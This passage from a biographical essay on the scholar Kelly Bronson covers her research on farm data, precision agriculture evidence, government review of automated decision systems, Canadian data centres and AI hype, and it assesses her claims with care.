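Bronson also researched how digital tools affect who owns land. In *Disciplining land through data* (2022), she and three colleagues examined whether the tools were making farmland more attractive to financial investors. Emily Duncan, the lead author, completed a doctorate on digital farm technology at the University of Guelph in 2023. The other two were Sarah Rotz, who had studied the effects of such technology on rural labour, and André Magnan, a sociologist at the University of Regina.

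Investors used to find farmland difficult because families owned most of it and its value depended on local conditions that outsiders could not easily judge. With several years of digital yield records for every field, an investment fund can compare farms it has never visited and check how well a tenant is looking after the land. Researchers call this process assetisation, because it turns land into something that investors can value and own for its expected income. AFRN's *Digitalization for Financialization* (2024), an online introduction to Duncan's research, describes how investors put money into farm technology, which then makes farms easier to invest in.

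From interviews with farmers and material from institutional investors, Duncan and colleagues concluded that digital tools were making access to land more unequal and reducing farmers' autonomy, and so did not yet count as responsible innovation. Such evidence can show what investors hope to do and what farmers fear, but it is much weaker on how far the tools have changed land ownership, because land prices also depend on interest rates, crop prices and demand for housing. To separate these causes, researchers would need sales records from areas where farmers adopted the tools at different times.

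The article also changes the question of who benefits from farm data. Bronson's book focused mostly on companies that sell to farmers. A grain farmer who gains from precise advice could still lose if a fund uses the same records to outbid the farmer for the field next door. The technology could therefore also harm large farms, which do best in the canola example.

### Networks and expert panels

At Ottawa, Bronson also runs the Canadian Network for Science and Democracy. The University of Ottawa says it has an American counterpart at Harvard under Sheila Jasanoff, a leading STS scholar. This is presumably the Science and Democracy Network, an international group that studies how to make decisions about science and technology more democratic. According to Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, the group's work has included a brief to the World Trade Organization in a dispute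 between members over genetically modified food. The University of Ottawa does not explain how closely the two networks work together.

Bronson returned to plant science through her work for the Council of Canadian Academies. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency had asked the council to identify the most significant risks to plant health in Canada, and the council appointed Bronson to its 14-member Expert Panel on Plant Health Risks, chaired by Deborah Buszard of the University of British Columbia. The council's *CCA Appoints Expert Panel on Plant Health Risks* lists plant scientists, a forest economist, an Indigenous entomologist and a research leader from the seed and pesticide company Corteva among the members.

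The plant health panel, unlike the New Brunswick Energy Institute, put a social scientist and an industry researcher on the same committee as the biologists, although a government agency still set the question. According to the University of Ottawa, the panel's report, *Cultivating Diversity*, called for a more inclusive system that connects researchers and governments with Indigenous peoples, farmers, foresters and citizen scientists. Bronson had been recommending something similar for years, but the report is a joint work and her contribution to it is unknown.

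## AI in food, data centres and advice to government, 2025 to December 2026

Bronson's influence on federal AI policy is easier to trace than her part in the plant health report. She and Jason Millar, her collaborator on "Diversity by design", worked out how outside experts should check the AI systems the government uses.

According to the University of Ottawa, she now leads the Science & Society collective, a research group with several large SSHRC grants. One of its projects is on the governance of data and AI in the food system, and another is on the environmental effects of data centres. The university also says she regularly advises the federal government, including the AI minister and the privacy commissioner's office, but it gives no dates or documents for that advice. Her work with Millar is documented in much more detail.

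### Checking the government's own AI

In 2019 the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets rules for federal departments, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It applies to software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. A department must first use a questionnaire to rate the system's likely impact from 1 to 4. If the rating is 2 or higher, outside experts must review the system before the department uses it. According to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, the government had never run such a review, so it engaged Bronson and Millar to design one.

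Millar said he and Bronson found no similar peer review in any other country. They borrowed instead from privacy assessments, environmental assessments and research ethics boards, then tried out their model in workshops with several departments, including the border agency and the agriculture department. The workshops showed that if a private company had supplied the software, its staff would have to spend time answering the reviewers' questions, and that departments needed to budget for this before signing a contract. Bronson also found that officials were assigning responsibility ad hoc. Her 2020 report with Millar named someone to be responsible for each step and recommended a team of AI ethics experts to serve the whole government.

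The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which federal publishers catalogued in 2025, credits that report as a key source. Bronson and Millar's team also commented on a draft in May 2024, according to a University of Ottawa notice. Under the guide, systems rated 2 or 3 need at least one expert reviewer, and those rated 4 need at least two independent reports. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

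This gives reviewers a much clearer job than members of the New Brunswick fracking roundtable had, and the department has to respond to them. But the department also chooses the reviewers and can reject their recommendations if it explains why. The guide recommends consulting affected groups only "where possible".

Reviewers also arrive late in a system's design, because they need a nearly finished system to examine. Bronson's history of seed breeding suggests that most of the important choices are already fixed by then. The guide tells departments to leave enough time to correct problems. Its main headings cover matters such as fairness, privacy, security and data quality. None covers whether the department should automate the decision at all, although reviewers may raise other ethical points.

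### What field trials show about precision agriculture

In *The Immaculate Conception of Data*, Bronson argued that there was little hard evidence for the environmental benefits of digital farming. *Reviewing the evidence on precision agriculture and environmental sustainability* (2026), a systematic review published in npj Sustainable Agriculture on 21 January, has since quantified this lack of evidence. PolCommTech's *The Environment and AI with Kelly Bronson* (2026), the web page for a podcast interview, lists the review as her recent work, though with the wrong first name.

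The review covered 444 English-language publications on precision agriculture and sustainability. Only 54 (12%) presented evidence from field trials or modelling. Forty-five of those (83%) showed an environmental benefit, such as lower use of fertilizer, pesticide, water or fuel, or better soil.

The other 390 publications offered no evidence of this kind, so they count neither for nor against the technology. Orzel (2024), in *Sowing Sustainable Agriculture*, a master's thesis that Bronson supervised, gives some idea of what such publications are like. Orzel had worked on an earlier count by Bronson's research group, in which 26 of 145 papers contained robust evidence. Most of the papers whose titles or abstracts promised environmental benefits either never explicitly measured sustainability or lacked detailed analysis.

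The 83% figure also isn't the chance that a farmer who buys a digital tool will help the environment, because researchers tend to test tools they expect to work, and journals may be more willing to publish good results than disappointing ones. It is a simple count, so a trial that saved 2% of the fertilizer has the same weight as one that saved 30%.

The strongest evidence is for variable-rate technology in grain farming. A computer changes the amount of fertilizer as the machine moves across a field, using sensor readings or a map of the soil or past yields. Farmers without the technology spread fertilizer evenly. Suppose a farmer normally applies 150 kilograms per hectare to a 100-hectare field, or 15,000 kilograms in all. If the crop on 30 of those hectares can use only 100 kilograms per hectare, the machine saves 1,500 kilograms, a tenth of the total.

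Savings like these are fairly easy to test, which probably explains why the evidence is best here. Researchers can fertilize some strips of a field at a uniform rate and others at a variable rate, then compare fertilizer use and grain yield. Companies have also designed most of their tools for grain farms. It is much harder to show that a tool has improved biodiversity, or that it would help a farm growing thirty vegetables.

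Using less fertilizer helps the climate. Fertilized soils give off nitrous oxide, which has at least 265 times the warming power of carbon dioxide, according to Inside Climate News' *The Farming Industry Has Embraced 'Precision Agriculture' and AI*. But a farm that uses less fertilizer can still lose soil and wildlife, and Orzel found that researchers often treated a cut in chemicals or water as proof of sustainability in general.

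### Who can use the findings

Equipment makers have promised much more than efficient fertilizing. *Precision Agriculture Improves Environmental Stewardship While Increasing Yields*, an announcement of a study by their American trade association and three farm and pesticide groups, claimed that precision equipment saves land, water, fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, and that farmers who have it "use less to grow more". The review supports part of this claim for grain, but doesn't support it for every tool, crop and kind of farm.

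Sceptics can also overstate their case. Celize Christy of the HEAL Food Alliance, an American advocacy group, told Inside Climate News that precision agriculture "really is not that much different". Her group points out that total fertilizer and pesticide use has risen since the technology arrived. That is a good reason not to rely on precision agriculture to reduce the total, but farmers might have used even more without it. The field trials are better evidence of what the equipment does, and most found some benefit.

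People who cite the review disagree about its main message. PolCommTech says it shows that precision agriculture benefits the environment. TABLE (2026), a website on food debates, began its summary by saying that some academics make claims "without presenting adequate evidence". Both descriptions are accurate, but either one alone would mislead a reader.

According to Inside Climate News, a draft of the US Farm Bill would let precision agriculture count as conservation, with the government paying up to 90% of a farmer's costs. Based on the evidence, there is a reasonable case for subsidizing variable-rate spreaders on grain farms, if the savings justify the price, but a much weaker one for subsidizing every product sold as precision agriculture.

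The review also does not refute one part of Bronson's earlier argument, her preference for cover crops and longer rotations over digital tools. The fertilizer trials compared variable-rate spreading with a control or a uniform application, so they show that digital tools can improve on a conventional grain farm, but not that they beat these alternatives. To compare them, researchers would need to test both on similar land for several years.

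### Two books on smart technology and AI

Bronson had meanwhile extended her interest in digital tools beyond farming. She edited *The Smartification of Everything* (2025) with Vincent Mirza and her earlier collaborator Mascha Gugganig. Its twenty contributions, by academics and artists, cover "smart" systems from phones to cities. The publisher presents smartness as partial, messy and contested, in contrast to the steady improvement that sellers of smart technology promise. A collection with so many subjects can show how the results of such systems vary from place to place, but it is less suited to measuring how often they succeed.

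Her next book, *AI at the Table*, is due in February 2027. She wrote it with Sarah-Louise Ruder, a food systems researcher at the University of the Fraser Valley in British Columbia. In its description, the publisher mentions automated greenhouses, wearable devices for livestock, voice recognition for fast-food orders and grocery prices that change automatically. The book's subject therefore includes restaurant workers and shoppers, who hardly figure in Bronson's research on farm data.

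According to the publisher, Ruder and Bronson argue that the risks and benefits of AI in food cannot be separated from each other or from older problems in the food system. They also reject the idea that AI's course is inevitable, and suggest what people can do about it, individually and together. The book is not out yet, so it is unclear how they support these claims. The media scholar Nick Couldry has praised the book, but he sits on the advisory board of its series, according to the University of California Press' *Co-Opting AI* page.

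### Mapping Canada's data centres

AI in greenhouses and grocery stores usually depends on computers in data centres elsewhere. Bronson's project maps data centres across Canada using publicly available information. Logothetis reports in *Canada announces new framework around data centre projects* that Bronson wants communities, including First Nations, to know the size of a proposed project and which companies are behind it before deciding what to do.

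There are many data centres to map. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, found more than 300 in operation. It also cited a York University analysis that counted more than 150 others announced or under construction, with an average power capacity over ten times that of the existing centres. If all were built, they would need roughly five times as much power as the current centres combined. However, companies do not build everything they announce, and public records may omit details such as the terms of a power contract.

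On 3 September 2026 the federal government published principles for responsible data-centre development. Bronson called the announcement "absolutely necessary", but wanted to know how officials would measure energy costs, environmental effects and local values when they judged a project's strategic value to Canadians. "These are still just principles," she said. Javad Fattahi, an electrical engineer at her university, called it "everything and nothing" because it did not explain how to meet its requirements or whether anyone could.

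Bronson discussed how to measure AI's effects in a November 2026 episode of *Wonks and War Rooms*, a podcast hosted by Elizabeth Dubois. According to PolCommTech's summary, she thinks that measuring only electricity or carbon narrows both the problem and the possible solutions. She would consider AI's whole life cycle, including mining, equipment manufacturing, and the labour and data it requires. She would also count land, because companies often put data centres on Indigenous land or in communities that mining and colonialism have already harmed.

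Much of Ontario's electricity comes from nuclear power, so a data centre there can have low carbon emissions. Mike Welland, an engineering physicist at McMaster University, told Global News that this makes the province a good fit, and that a centre could cool its machines with lake water and then return the water. He acknowledged that the returned water would carry heat into the lake. A carbon figure would not include that heat, the mines that supplied the metals or the people who live beside the site.

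Some of these effects are easier to add to an assessment than others. Engineers can measure the temperature of a lake and auditors can trace some of the metal in a chip, but no measurement can settle whether a First Nation should accept a data centre on its land. Bronson's claim about where companies build is factual, and she could use her own map to test it, but she would need to compare the chosen sites with others that had similar land prices and access to power.

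*Canadians aren't sold on the data centre boom* (Kervin, 2026) reports a poll in which nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted their provinces to limit large data centres. Their main concerns were the familiar ones of water use and electricity costs. Mining and distant labour may matter a great deal even if they don't drive local opposition. Electricity costs do raise one of Bronson's usual questions, though, because a data centre can be profitable for its owner while its neighbours pay higher bills.

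### Canada's AI strategy and its public value

In mid-2026, the federal government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* under the slogan "AI for All". The government plans data centres of at least 100 megawatts, about an eighth of the output of a typical Canadian nuclear reactor. It also aims to increase the use of AI in five parts of the economy, including agriculture, according to Global News.

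Bronson thinks the strategy treats AI as a public good without examining whether it is one. According to PolCommTech's summary of the podcast, she thinks it lacks a process that gives affected communities and workers a say in what counts as strategic value. Evidence from farming supports her case. The 2026 review found good evidence for one use of precision technology on one kind of farm, which is not enough to show that more AI would be good for agriculture in general.

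The strategy also promises "robust environmental standards, and tangible benefits for local communities" and proposes limits on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set prices. The Logic reported that federal planning for digital infrastructure would also take account of water, the source of the electricity and the need to replace chips.

These promises address Bronson's complaint about measurement better than her complaint about who decides. Officials could set strict limits on water and carbon and still treat the need for a data centre as settled. Some of the advice they received tended to do the same. According to The Logic, several members of the government's AI Strategy Task Force wanted Ottawa to help data centres obtain power and to speed up their approval.

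Elected governments can still refuse data centres. On the day the federal strategy came out, Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, rejected a hyperscale data centre, one of the largest kind, because he saw "a big threat to the environment and not much benefit to the economy". He didn't need a new process to judge the project's value to the province. Saskatchewan, however, approved a data centre that local people had protested against. What residents can achieve seems to depend heavily on who is in office.

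Giving communities more say would not produce agreement either. In an Angus Reid poll of about 1,800 Canadians, released in June 2026, 68% said they would oppose a large AI data centre near their home, while 46% agreed that Canada needs its own AI data centres to keep control of the technology, so at least 14% held both views. If every community can refuse, Canada may end up relying on foreign data centres that many of the same people distrust. Bronson's proposal would need a way to choose between national and local interests.

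### Hype and the "probability of doom"

Bronson also thinks exaggerated claims about AI help industry and engineers keep control of decisions. PolCommTech's summary gives as examples the promise that AI will end world hunger and talk of a "probability of doom". This phrase, often shortened to p(doom), means a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

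Her example is the fully autonomous greenhouse. If people accept that it will help feed the world, the remaining questions are mostly for engineers. But hunger today is largely a matter of access and distribution, as Inside Climate News notes, so growing more food by machine may do little for people who cannot afford it. A more realistic goal for the same technology is to reduce Canada's reliance on American greens. PolCommTech links to a CBC report on a farmer, Jay Willmot, whose machine-grown lettuce might help do this.

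Talk of catastrophe could similarly lead to scientized decision-making. If the greatest danger comes from how a future AI system behaves, the people who build such systems seem best qualified to deal with it, and a town's worries about its water seem minor.

But fear of catastrophe has also led people in the industry to ask for outside control. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Bronson could reply that technical staff still defined the problem and that the letter was about tools. Even so, the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow their employers down, which is hard to explain if such warnings only protect the industry's control.

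Her argument concerns the political effects of these warnings, so it cannot show that they are wrong. A company might benefit from warning about a real danger. If the danger is real, the communities and workers she wants to include have as much at stake as the engineers, and her case for giving them a say applies to catastrophic risk as well as to water and land.
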